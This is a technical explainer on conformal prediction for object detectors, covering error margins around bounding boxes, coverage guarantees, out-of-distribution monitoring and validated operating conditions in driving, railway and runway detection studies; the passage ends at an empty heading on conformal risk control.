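# Conformal and self-aware object detection: can a detector recognise inputs outside its validated conditions?

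## Object detectors and the conditions they are validated for

An object detector, now almost always a neural network, finds the objects in an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes around them, each with a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars with driver assistance use detectors to find other road users, and aerospace engineers are developing detectors that find the runway in a camera image during landing.

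A detector returns an answer for any image it receives, even one quite unlike those its developers tested it on. Two lines of research deal with this problem. The first, conformal prediction, is a family of statistical methods that add error margins to a model's output. The margins are proven to be wide enough at a chosen average rate, as long as new images come from the same source as those used to set the margins. The second, self-aware detection, examines whether a system can recognise when an individual output is unreliable and withhold it.

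### From a street image to a list of boxes

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical object detector processes an image. The detector first produces many raw boxes, often thousands, each with four coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a list of class probabilities. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. If a box around a pedestrian has an objectness score of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian", its confidence score is 0.72. Other detectors compute the confidence score differently.

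Many of the raw boxes are near copies of one another. A step called non-maximum suppression compares boxes that overlap heavily and deletes the less confident ones, such as a second box around the same pedestrian with a score of 0.55. A confidence threshold then removes every remaining box that scores too low. Suppose suppression leaves three "pedestrian" boxes: the nearer pedestrian at 0.72, a lamppost at 0.60 and the half-hidden pedestrian at 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the lamppost box but removes the box around the half-hidden pedestrian, so the part of the car that plans braking receives no information about that person.

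### Measuring a detector

Engineers grade the output by comparing it with boxes people drew around the real objects. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, although the predicted box misses a quarter of the true one.

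A predicted box counts as a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with a real object reaches a set level, commonly 0.5. A box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a matching box is a missed object, or false negative. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires an IoU of 0.7 for a runway detector, a level at which the box in the example would fail. Duplicate boxes also count against the detector. The evaluation plan in *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot, allows at most one true positive per real object.

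Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. To draw the curve for a class, the evaluator ranks all its predicted boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall at each step down the list. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP, and a stricter version also averages over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

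In the street image, the top-ranked box is correct, the next is the lamppost and the last is correct. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and two thirds when recall reaches 1, so the AP is about 0.83 with the usual interpolation. With its threshold at 0.5, however, the detector finds one of the two pedestrians and adds the lamppost, so precision and recall are both 0.5. The same gap between AP and performance at one threshold can occur in a real evaluation, which pools thousands of images. A detector in use needs a single threshold, which AP does not require, and somebody has to choose it on separate data. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, picks the threshold that maximises a score weighting recall above precision on a validation set. Dario and colleagues weighted the two equally and chose a threshold of 0.695. At that threshold, their detector had a precision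 of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781, and it made at least one error on about 20% of 2,212 test images.

### Validated conditions and the operational design domain

Such figures apply to images like those they were measured on. A detector's validated conditions are the range of scenes, weather, sensors and objects for which someone has measured its performance and found it acceptable. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, is a written specification of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users a vehicle will meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum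 adopted the rules in June 2026.

Ideally the ODD and the validated conditions coincide, but specifying a condition is much easier than testing for it. Dario and colleagues require the aircraft to be inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. Only 64% of an existing set of 12,212 synthetic training images lay inside the cone, and they discarded the rest. They could not check the weather condition because the images' metadata contains no weather information.

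In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to explain how the operational design domain (ODD), the training data and the inputs a model handles correctly can differ. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training set may contain too few pictures of the sign for the model to learn it. A model can also fail to learn a sign that is both inside the ODD and in the training set, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

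Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as some reference set, usually the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The rare European sign is OOD relative to the model's training data but still within the ODD. Nobody can map the region where the model works, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image.

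An input can be outside the ODD without being much more likely to cause a detector error. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues built an automatic check that rejects any image taken from outside the approach cone. Going by their published rates, the check rejected about 20% of the test images, and the detector made an error on 22% of those, compared with just under 20% of the images the check accepted. Leaving the cone therefore hardly changed the odds of failure. The experiment tested one small detector on synthetic images in good light, and crossing another boundary, such as into fog, could matter far more.

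### Fog, a foreign road and an unknown animal

An input can fall outside the validated conditions because the image is degraded, the scene or camera has changed, or the image contains an object of a class the detector was not trained to detect.

Fog degrades images of a familiar road by fading the outlines of cars and pedestrians, even though the objects themselves are unchanged. Glare, blur and sensor noise do similar damage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver assistance in reduced visibility. The cars had a system for recognising degraded camera performance, but in the crashes the regulator reviewed, it missed the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three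 of the nine crashes. The investigation is still open, and these concerns are not yet a finding of a defect.

Some types of image degradation harm detection more than others. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to their runway images, the share of images with a detection error rose from 20% to 24% in light fog and 29% in the heaviest fog. The strongest random pixel noise raised it to 82%.

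An image from a road in another country may be sharp and still fall outside the conditions the detector was validated for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ from what the designers expected. The detector still has to find cars and pedestrians, but they look different and appear in different places. A change in appearance that leaves the object classes the same is usually called domain shift (or covariate shift), and the term also covers the foggy road. The two cases are still worth distinguishing, because a check for low contrast may detect fog but will not detect an unfamiliar road on a clear day.

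Semantic novelty occurs when a detector meets an object whose class it has not learned. An example is a deer stepping in front of a car, in good light and on a familiar road, when the car's detector has learned only cars, pedestrians and bicycles. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors in general as producing class probabilities that sum to 1 over the learned classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The detector may draw no box around the deer, or it may draw one and label it "pedestrian", perhaps with high confidence. Hodge and colleagues point out that known and unknown objects can share texture or shape, which makes them hard to separate for an algorithm that relies on such features.

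An animal can also be within the ODD even if the detector has no class for it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, experts reviewing the draft UN rules noted that the text already treated animals as operationally relevant. Leaving deer off a detector's list of classes would probably not exclude them from an ODD that includes country roads.

A real input can depart from the validated conditions in several of these ways at once. For example, a foreign road may have both fog and unfamiliar signs. Such departures are not always harmful. Hodge and colleagues stress that an autonomous system can handle something new safely, and they criticise studies that treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

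### Ranking inputs and choosing a threshold

A monitor scores an input or a detection and decides whether to trust it. Published comparisons of monitors mostly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor ranks a random OOD case as more suspicious than a random ID case. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD cases that the monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID cases, so lower is better. "Positive" here means accepted as ID, so this rate is unrelated to a detector's false positive boxes.

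Suppose a monitor gives suspicion scores to 20 ordinary street images and 5 foggy ones. Eighteen of the ordinary images score between 11 and 30, one scores 40 and one scores 70. The foggy images score 35, 50, 60, 80 and 90. The foggy image has the higher score in 96 of the 100 possible pairs of one ordinary and one foggy image, so the AUROC is 96%. To accept 19 of the 20 ordinary images, the monitor must accept every score up to 40. It then also accepts one of the five foggy images, the one that scores 35, so the FPR95 is 20%.

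Suppose a new camera raises every score by 30. The order of the images is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 96%. But all the ordinary images now score above 40, and a monitor that still uses 40 as its threshold rejects them all. FPR95 would not reveal the problem either, because whoever computes it picks a new threshold using the test data and its ID and OOD labels, while a monitor on the road has to use a threshold chosen beforehand.

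Neither figure reflects how common unusual inputs are. If 1 image in 100 is foggy, then among 10,000 images the monitor at its original setting correctly rejects 80 of the 100 foggy ones and wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about six in seven rejections are wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false rejection (refusing an input from within the validated conditions) and of a false acceptance (accepting one from outside them). Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write the permitted error rates into the requirements at the start, as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

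### Four separate questions

Most conformal methods for detectors widen each predicted box by a margin. Their guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the widened box contains the true one.

If a detector's confidence scores are accurate, about 70% of the boxes with a score near 0.7 are correct. Zouzou and colleagues warn that raw confidence scores often overstate or understate the true uncertainty. Even perfectly accurate scores would cover only the boxes that the detector reports, as the plan in *Zephyron* acknowledges. They would not cover a half-hidden pedestrian that the detector missed.

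Is this input unusual? AUROC and FPR95 bear on this question, and the answer depends on the reference data.

Whether the system should act on the output depends on the alternatives as well as on the image. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated parking, requires a check of the operational design domain (ODD) conditions before the feature starts. It also allows the trip to continue after an apparent exit from the ODD, caused for instance by a brief positioning error, if a further check confirms that the vehicle is inside. In other settings, the sensible response might be to slow down or hand control to a person.

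A detector can draw a good box on an unusual input and still be badly wrong in its confidence. For example, a widened box may contain a whole deer that the detector labels "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.9. The car should still brake, even though the label is wrong.

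## Conformal intervals around detected boxes

Conformal methods set the margin around a detected box by measuring how far the same detector's boxes missed in the past. Most detection studies use split conformal prediction, which measures those errors on labelled images not used in training. Engineers can add it to any trained detector without retraining. Its coverage guarantee holds even for a poor detector, though the margins will be wide.

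### From past errors to a margin

We start with the left edge of the box. The engineers run the detector on the held-back images (the calibration set) and pair each detected object with the box a person drew around it. For each pair, they calculate the residual, which is the predicted position of the left edge minus its true position. Positions are measured in pixels from the left of the image, so a residual of 5 means the object extends 5 pixels beyond the predicted edge, and a residual of −3 means the predicted edge lies 3 pixels outside the object.

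They then pick an error rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% target. The margin is the k-th smallest of the n residuals, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 residuals and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest residual is 6 pixels, the system moves the left edge of every new box 6 pixels outwards.

The margin can also be negative. *TriCCOT* (2026), a design for detecting space objects with onboard hardware, corrects each side of the box separately. It moves a side inwards if the detector usually places that side too far out.

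Conformal prediction can use measures of error other than residuals. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines the method for any score that is larger when a candidate answer fits the input worse. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score. The method therefore also works for class labels, where it produces a set of plausible classes.

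### Why the margin is wide enough on average

The proof assumes only exchangeability. Z₁, …, Zₙ are the calibration cases, each consisting of an input and its true answer, and Zₙ₊₁ is the new case. These n + 1 cases are exchangeable if reordering them in any way does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, because dealing one ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

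Because the detector is fixed and the same formula produces every residual, exchangeable cases give exchangeable residuals. If no two residuals are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list of all n + 1 residuals. The probability that it comes k-th or earlier is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

In practice the true edge is unknown, and so is the new residual, so the margin is the k-th smallest calibration residual. The result still holds. If the new residual ranks k-th or earlier in the full list, at most k − 1 calibration residuals are smaller, so the margin is at least as large as the new residual. If it ranks later, at least k calibration residuals are smaller, and the margin falls short. The widened edge therefore reaches the true edge exactly when the new residual ranks k-th or earlier, which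 completes the proof. Ties can only raise the probability of coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), or one percentage point when n is 99.

The proof holds regardless of the detector's accuracy, the distribution of its errors or the images it was trained on. Zouzou and colleagues trained their runway detectors only on synthetic images, then tested conformal margins on a set that also contained real photographs. The proof allows this, provided that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same mixture. But the calibration images must be kept out of training, because a detector usually makes smaller errors on images it has learned from, and margins based on those errors would be too narrow.

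Exchangeability is hard to arrange for images. Neighbouring video frames are near copies of each other, so a thousand consecutive frames contain much less information than a thousand separate scenes. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) took their images from videos of 25 French railway lines and left at least three seconds between one detection and the next to limit this dependence. Having several objects in one image causes a similar problem. Most detection studies treat each box as a separate case, but two boxes from the same dark image are likely to have related errors, and shuffling them among boxes from other images would change the joint distribution. The runway data avoid this second problem because each image has only one labelled runway.

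The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, which may by chance contain unusually easy cases. For a single edge with a 90% target and independent cases, long-run coverage has a standard deviation across calibration sets of about three percentage points with 99 boxes per set and about one point with 999.

### Covering all four sides

A widened box contains the object only if all four of its edges lie far enough out. If each edge has a 10% chance of falling short, the box could fail up to 40% of the time, because the edges might never fall short together. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the edges. For a 90% box-level target, each edge gets α = 0.1/4 = 0.025. The chance that at least one edge falls short is then at most 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, however the errors on different edges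 are related.

With 99 calibration boxes, k for each side is 100 × 0.975 = 97.5, rounded up to 98. The margin for each side is its 98th smallest residual, which only one calibration box exceeds (if there are no ties). Suppose the margins are 6 pixels on the left, 4 at the top, 5 on the right and 9 at the bottom. A predicted box that runs from 200 to 260 across the image and from 120 to 220 down it then expands to run from 194 to 265 and from 116 to 229. If the true object runs from 197 to 262 and from 118 to 224, the new box contains it. If the object's left edge is at 192 instead, the box counts as a failure even though its other three sides are far enough out. Because k is rounded up, each side fails with probability at most 2%, so the box contains the object with probability at least 92%, slightly above the target.

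A small calibration set can make the margin infinite. With 39 boxes, k is exactly 39 and the margin is the largest residual in the set. With 38 boxes, 39 × 0.975 = 38.025, which rounds up to 39, and there is no 39th residual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines the k-th smallest value of a list as infinite when the list is shorter than k. The guarantee still holds, since an infinite box contains everything, but the box is useless. Stricter targets need more data, with at least 399 boxes for 99% coverage and 3,999 for 99.9%. At those minimum sizes, the margin on each side depends only on the largest error on that side.

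The Bonferroni correction usually gives more coverage than necessary. If each side succeeded exactly 97.5% of the time and the four errors were independent, 90.4% of boxes would contain their objects. If all four sides always failed together, the figure would be 97.5%. Real coverage would probably fall between these figures, because a half-hidden object tends to cause errors on several sides at once.

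Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, tested an alternative on a larger railway dataset. For each calibration box they took only the largest of its four residuals, found the k-th smallest of those maxima at the full α = 0.1, and used the result as the margin on every side. If the worst side is within the margin, the other three are too, so they did not need to divide α by four. The drawback is that a detector whose errors occur mainly at the top gets the same margin at the bottom.

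The experiment used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. With a detector called DiffusionDet, separate margins for the four sides gave 96% coverage against a target of 90%, and the single margin gave 92%. The single margin also produced smaller boxes. The average stretch, defined as the square root of the ratio of the widened area to the original area, fell from 1.88 to 1.53. Another detector, DETR, still had 99% coverage with the single margin, so the Bonferroni correction cannot have been the only reason for the excess coverage.

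### What the margins did for railway signals

In the smaller railway study, Andéol and colleagues labelled 1,395 images by hand and used 300 to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. They chose DiffusionDet, which others had trained on general photographs, and kept only its "traffic light" detections. Without margins, the predicted box fully contained the signal in only 10.6% of detected cases. The target was 90%. Additive margins, which add a fixed number of pixels to each side, raised the rate to 92.1%, and multiplicative margins, which depend on the size of the box, raised it to 89.4%.

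Detectors learn to draw boxes close to the true outline, and a box one pixel too narrow on one side fails the containment test. If each edge were equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the object, independently of the others, only one box in sixteen would contain its object. The initial 10.6% therefore does not imply that the other boxes were badly wrong. Most of the improvement comes from making the boxes larger, which the detector's training never rewarded.

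The 89.4% result does not contradict the guarantee either, because the guarantee is for an average, and a single test set can fall slightly below it. If the study's 2,382 labelled signals were spread evenly over its images, the test set had about 670 of them, and the 0.6-point shortfall amounts to about four signals.

The multiplicative version added 22% of the box's width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. The area of the average box grew by a factor of about 2.26. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the box is used. A second program that reads the signal's colour can search a larger region, but the larger box may also include a neighbouring signal for another track.

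### Fixed, proportional and scaled margins

An additive margin is the same for every box. If it is 10 pixels on each side, a distant signal 12 pixels wide gets a box 32 pixels wide, and a nearby one 200 pixels wide gets a box 220 pixels wide. The margin is also the same in every image, clear or foggy, so its size doesn't indicate whether a particular image is difficult.

For a multiplicative margin, engineers divide each residual by the predicted width or height before sorting, then multiply the resulting margin by the size of the new box. A margin of 0.1 is then about 1 pixel for the distant signal and 20 for the near one. Andéol and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which version will work better. They cite earlier researchers who detected pedestrians from a car and preferred additive margins, because multiplicative ones would be too large to be useful around a pedestrian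 close to the camera.

Neither version accounts for how hard an object is to locate. A pedestrian behind a parked car and one in the open may have boxes of the same size, but the detector is less certain where the hidden one ends. An uncertainty-scaled margin uses an estimate of that uncertainty, σ, for each box. The engineers divide each calibration residual by σ, find the k-th smallest ratio and multiply it by the σ of the new box. If the k-th ratio is 2.5, a box with σ = 2 pixels gets a margin of 5 pixels, and one with σ = 8 pixels gets a margin of 20. The rank argument applies to the ratios as it did to the residuals, so coverage holds even if σ is a poor estimate, although the extra width then goes to the wrong boxes.

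Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, obtained σ from an ensemble of detectors, so σ is large where the detectors disagree about an edge. They also tried quantile regression, in which the network learns a low and a high estimate for each edge and the conformal step widens or narrows the range between them.

Their intervals are two-sided, so each true edge should lie within a band around the predicted edge. The outer limits of the four bands form a box that a car can steer around. The inner limits mark a region that should lie inside the object, which could help a robot arm decide where to grip.

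The conformal step is important because the raw uncertainty estimates were far too small. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the uncalibrated intervals from an ensemble of five detectors contained all four true edges for only 21% of objects, against a target of 90%. Gaussian YOLO, a detector that estimates its own uncertainty, reached 8%. Plain conformal intervals reached 88% with the same type of detector as the ensemble, at an average width of 55 pixels, compared with 12 for the ensemble.

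Timans and colleagues separated their results by object size on BDD100k, a set of American driving images. Fixed margins met the overall coverage target and covered small objects well, but fell significantly short on large ones. The adaptive methods, ensemble and quantile, gave more even coverage across sizes, though their intervals were somewhat wider on average. The proof does not guarantee coverage for each size, so this improvement is an experimental result for this dataset.

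### Runway detection and conformal average precision

Containment has a practical purpose in the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues studied. The detector finds the runway, the system crops the image to the box, and a second network locates the runway's corners in the crop. The system then calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. The position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible, which can happen when the box cuts off the end of the runway. A box that is much too large is also a problem, because resizing the crop blurs the position of the corners.

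They calibrated YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 with α = 0.3 for the whole box, which gives a target coverage of 70%. Observed coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, slightly above the target, as expected from the Bonferroni correction. The average additive margin per side was 8.8 pixels for YOLOv5 and 7.0 for YOLOv6, on boxes with sides typically close to 200 pixels. Multiplicative margins were wider on average, at 12.2 and 9.9 pixels, but they enlarged the boxes slightly less in proportion because most of the added pixels went to boxes that were already large.

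To measure the trade-off, they changed the definition of a true positive in average precision. Under their conformal average precision, a box must still reach the usual IoU with the true runway, which penalises boxes that are too large, and must also contain all of it, which penalises boxes that are too small.

| Detector and margin | Ordinary average precision | Conformal average precision |
|---|---|---|
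| YOLOv5, none | 96.88 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv5, additive | 92.67 | 56.86 |
| YOLOv5, multiplicative | 96.17 | 55.84 |
| YOLOv6, none | 98.13 | 1.31 |
| YOLOv6, additive | 95.09 | 55.75 |
| YOLOv6, multiplicative | 96.71 | 52.71 |

Detectors with almost perfect ordinary average precision score close to zero when their boxes must contain the whole runway. Adding margins to the boxes fixes most of this but lowers ordinary average precision by one to four points, because some widened boxes no longer overlap the runway closely enough.

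A score of 57 is roughly what we should expect from boxes with 77% coverage. Each box that fails to contain its runway counts as a false positive, and the runway counts as missed. Precision and recall are then both about 0.77, so the area under a flat precision-recall curve is 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59.

The 70% target is the more serious limitation. Almost one runway in four still extends beyond its widened box, which is far too many for a landing aid that relies on this step alone. A smaller α would reduce that fraction but make the crops larger.

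### A 60% guarantee on driving data

The meaning of α differs between studies, which can make comparisons misleading. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) reports driving results for α = 0.1, but applies that rate to each coordinate. The guaranteed coverage for the whole box is therefore 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60%. Observed coverage was between 71% and 75%, well above the guarantee, but a reader who took α = 0.1 as a 90% target for the whole box would conclude that the method had failed. Independent errors on the four coordinates would give 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the higher observed coverage suggests that the errors tend to occur together.

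Their detector, EfficientDet, learned to predict the variance of its own error for each coordinate. This gives σ in a single run of the network, whereas an ensemble has to run several. They used 1,589 predictions from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and 37,189 from BDD, and averaged over 100 random divisions of each into 80% calibration and 20% evaluation data. (A third dataset tested changed conditions.)

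Scaling the margins by σ raised the average IoU between the widened box and the true one from 75.0% to 80.4% on KITTI and from 43.2% to 46.2% on BDD. Coverage fell from 75% to 72% on KITTI and from 74% to 72% on BDD, and these differences were statistically significant. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed 60%, and in that sense Ries and colleagues are right that the gain did not sacrifice coverage. However, part of the better fit may come from covering fewer objects.

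The other measure, the interval score, is fairer because it adds a penalty for each true edge outside its interval, in proportion to its distance from the interval. Lower scores are better, and scaling reduced the score by 18% on KITTI but only 8% on BDD, the larger dataset.

### When the class label may be wrong

A detector may place the edges of cars more accurately than those of bicycles, so a single margin for all classes could cover too many cars and too few bicycles. With a separate margin for each class, based only on calibration objects of that class, the rank argument applies within each class. However, a new object's true class is unknown, so the system has to choose the margin using the predicted class. If the detector mistakes a bus for a truck, the system uses the truck margin, and the guarantee for buses no longer applies.

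Timans and colleagues solve this with two conformal steps. First, they build a set of plausible classes for each new object. For each class, they use the calibration objects that really belong to it to find a cut-off that about 99% of those objects' predicted probabilities reach. The new object's set contains every class whose predicted probability reaches its cut-off. Second, they take the widest box margin on each side among the classes in the set.

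Suppose the detector gives an object a probability of 0.55 for "truck", 0.30 for "bus" and 0.10 for "car", and the cut-offs are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40 respectively. Only truck and bus meet their cut-offs, so they form the class set. If the left margin is 11 pixels for trucks and 14 for buses, the system uses the larger margin, 14. The box is then wide enough for either class at the chosen rate, even if the detector's first guess is wrong.

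The class step can fail for 1% of objects and the box step for 10%. Timans and colleagues multiply the two success rates, 0.99 × 0.90, to get 89.1%, which assumes that the failures are independent. Ries and colleagues object that a distant or half-hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the product is still a valid lower bound if the two successes are positively correlated. The dispute hardly matters at these error rates, because the chance that either step fails is at most 11% however the failures are related, which leaves at least 89%.

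In Timans and colleagues' experiments on COCO, BDD100k and the city driving dataset Cityscapes, the two-step method reached its targets for both labels and boxes. Its class sets averaged four classes or fewer. Using all classes also reached the targets, but with much wider boxes. Using only the detector's top class gave the narrowest boxes, but it left out the true label too often, and its box coverage also tended to fall short. The two-step boxes covered more objects than the target required, because the rule gives an unlikely class in the set as much weight as the most likely one.

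Ries and colleagues tested a version of the method that adds a class step only on KITTI, because the class sets on their other data would have been too large to be useful. With α = 0.05 for each coordinate and 0.01 for the class, the guaranteed coverage is about 79%, and the observed coverage was 88%. The scaled boxes had an average IoU of 70% with the true boxes, compared with 59% for the unscaled boxes, so scaling helped more here than without the class step.

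Calculating a separate margin for each class also splits the calibration data into smaller groups. A rare class needs at least 39 boxes for a finite margin at 90% with the Bonferroni correction, and at least 99 objects for a 99% class cut-off to exclude anything. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 examples per class for stable results, which some of their classes did not reach. The guarantee also applies only to classes the detector was trained on, so no class set can include the correct label for a deer if deer was not one of those classes.

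### An average over detected objects

A 90% target is an average over detected objects, so the chance that a particular box in a particular image contains its object may be higher or lower. Suppose 80% of detected objects are in plain view and the widened boxes contain 98% of them, while the other 20% are half-hidden and the boxes contain only 58%. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. A driver behind a line of parked vans may meet mostly half-hidden pedestrians, and the overall figure would badly overstate coverage there.

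Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger because it requires the success rate to reach the target for each input. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

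The guarantee also excludes objects the detector missed. Calibration uses only objects that match a predicted box, because a missed object has no predicted edges for calculating a residual. In the street image described earlier, the conformal step widens the boxes around the nearer pedestrian and the lamppost, but the half-hidden pedestrian no longer has a box to widen. If a detector finds 60% of objects and 90% of those fall inside their widened boxes, only 54% of all objects are covered. Guarantees that count missed objects need another method, conformal risk control.

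Because of this restriction, narrow margins can mean that a detector finds only easy objects. In the larger railway study, YOLOv5 had the smallest stretch of the detectors tested, between 1.33 and 1.36 after further training on railway images. Andéol and colleagues explain that it produced very few boxes but placed them accurately. Its average precision was 0.36, compared with 0.45 for DiffusionDet, whose boxes needed more widening. Choosing the detector with the tightest conformal boxes would therefore have meant missing more signals.

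The margins and the scope of the guarantee also depend on the rule for matching boxes to objects. Both railway studies and Timans and colleagues count an object as found if the IoU with its predicted box reaches a threshold, which is 0.3 in the larger railway study and 0.5 in Timans and colleagues' work. A higher threshold removes the worst boxes from calibration, which narrows the margins, but the guarantee then applies to fewer objects. A deployed system cannot check which of its boxes would meet the threshold, because that would require the true boxes.

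### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

Barber and colleagues explain why no useful conformal method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual image without further assumptions. They restate a theorem proved by Vovk and, separately, by Lei and Wasserman. If a method achieves this conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, then under any distribution its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

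This is because a finite sample cannot rule out a small pocket of unusual cases. If only one image in a million falls inside some region of inputs, a calibration set of 1,000 images will miss that region with probability 99.9%. Suppose two worlds are identical except that, in the second, the true box edges inside the region can lie almost anywhere. The calibration data will nearly always look the same in both worlds, so the method must give nearly the same intervals in both. To reach 90% coverage inside the region in the second world, its intervals there must be enormous, so they must be enormous in the first world too. The same argument works for a small region around almost any input.

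The edges of a box cannot leave the image, so "infinite" here means a band that spans most of it. Pixel values are discrete, so an exact image could recur, but this exception is of little help because a camera on a moving car practically never records the same image twice.

Barber and colleagues then consider the weaker goal of coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the population, rather than for each input. A crude way to achieve this is to run an ordinary conformal method with the much smaller error rate αδ. For 95% coverage in groups that make up at least 10% of cases, the overall error rate has to be 0.5%. A group with a 10% share and an error rate above 5% would by itself push the overall error rate above 0.5%, so no such group can exist.

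A crude way to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of detected objects is to require 99.9% coverage overall, which takes at least 3,999 calibration boxes with the Bonferroni correction. Their main theorem shows that, for continuous inputs, no method with this guarantee can produce intervals substantially shorter on average than those from this approach and its randomised variants. The guarantee is hard to achieve because it must also hold for strange groups that nobody would think to define, and one of them might contain exactly the cases where the detector fails.

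Coverage is achievable for a limited list of groups defined in advance. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a margin for each group and uses the widest if an input belongs to several. With enough data and a simple enough collection of groups, the intervals come close to the best possible ones of that form. Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar errors, so that calibration cases near the new one are informative. That assumption is difficult to check for a neural network, because its output can change sharply after a small change in the image.

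An engineer could therefore calibrate separately for day and night, or for near and distant objects. Each group needs its own calibration boxes, and the system must identify which group a new image or object belongs to. A 90% target in fog, for example, requires at least 39 detected objects in foggy calibration images and a reliable way to recognise fog on the road.

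## Guarantees that count missed objects

Suppose a street image shows ten pedestrians. The detector finds six of them, and each of the six widened boxes contains its pedestrian. Coverage is then 100% for detected pedestrians but 60% for all pedestrians in the image, because four have no box. The margins in the previous section guarantee only coverage of detected objects, but a car that has to brake for pedestrians depends on coverage of all of them.

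Counting missed objects can reverse a comparison between detectors. In the larger railway study, the further-trained YOLOv5 had the smallest stretch, 1.33, when only detected signals counted. Andéol and colleagues then chose margins so that, on average, at most 10% of all labelled signals in an image would lie partly or wholly outside the predicted boxes. YOLOv5 then needed a stretch of 13.06, compared with 3.22 for DiffusionDet, because it predicted few boxes and these had to expand to cover signals it had missed.

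### Averaging over objects or over images

Even when every object counts, the average can be taken over objects or over images. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two lung scans. The detector finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in the other. Pooling the nodules gives 10 out of 12, or 83%, while averaging the two scans gives 70%. The paper averages over scans because a pooled figure can be high even when the detector fails on a few difficult scans.

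Andéol and colleagues call these object-level and image-level guarantees in their work on sequential risk control. They prefer image-level guarantees, which require only the images to be independent, not the objects within each image.

An image with no objects gets a loss of zero, which lowers the image-level average. If 40% of the images show an empty road, an average miss rate of 10% allows a rate of almost 17% in the images that contain objects. Engineers who want a guarantee about occupied roads should therefore leave empty images out of both the calibration set and the claim.

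### Conformal risk control

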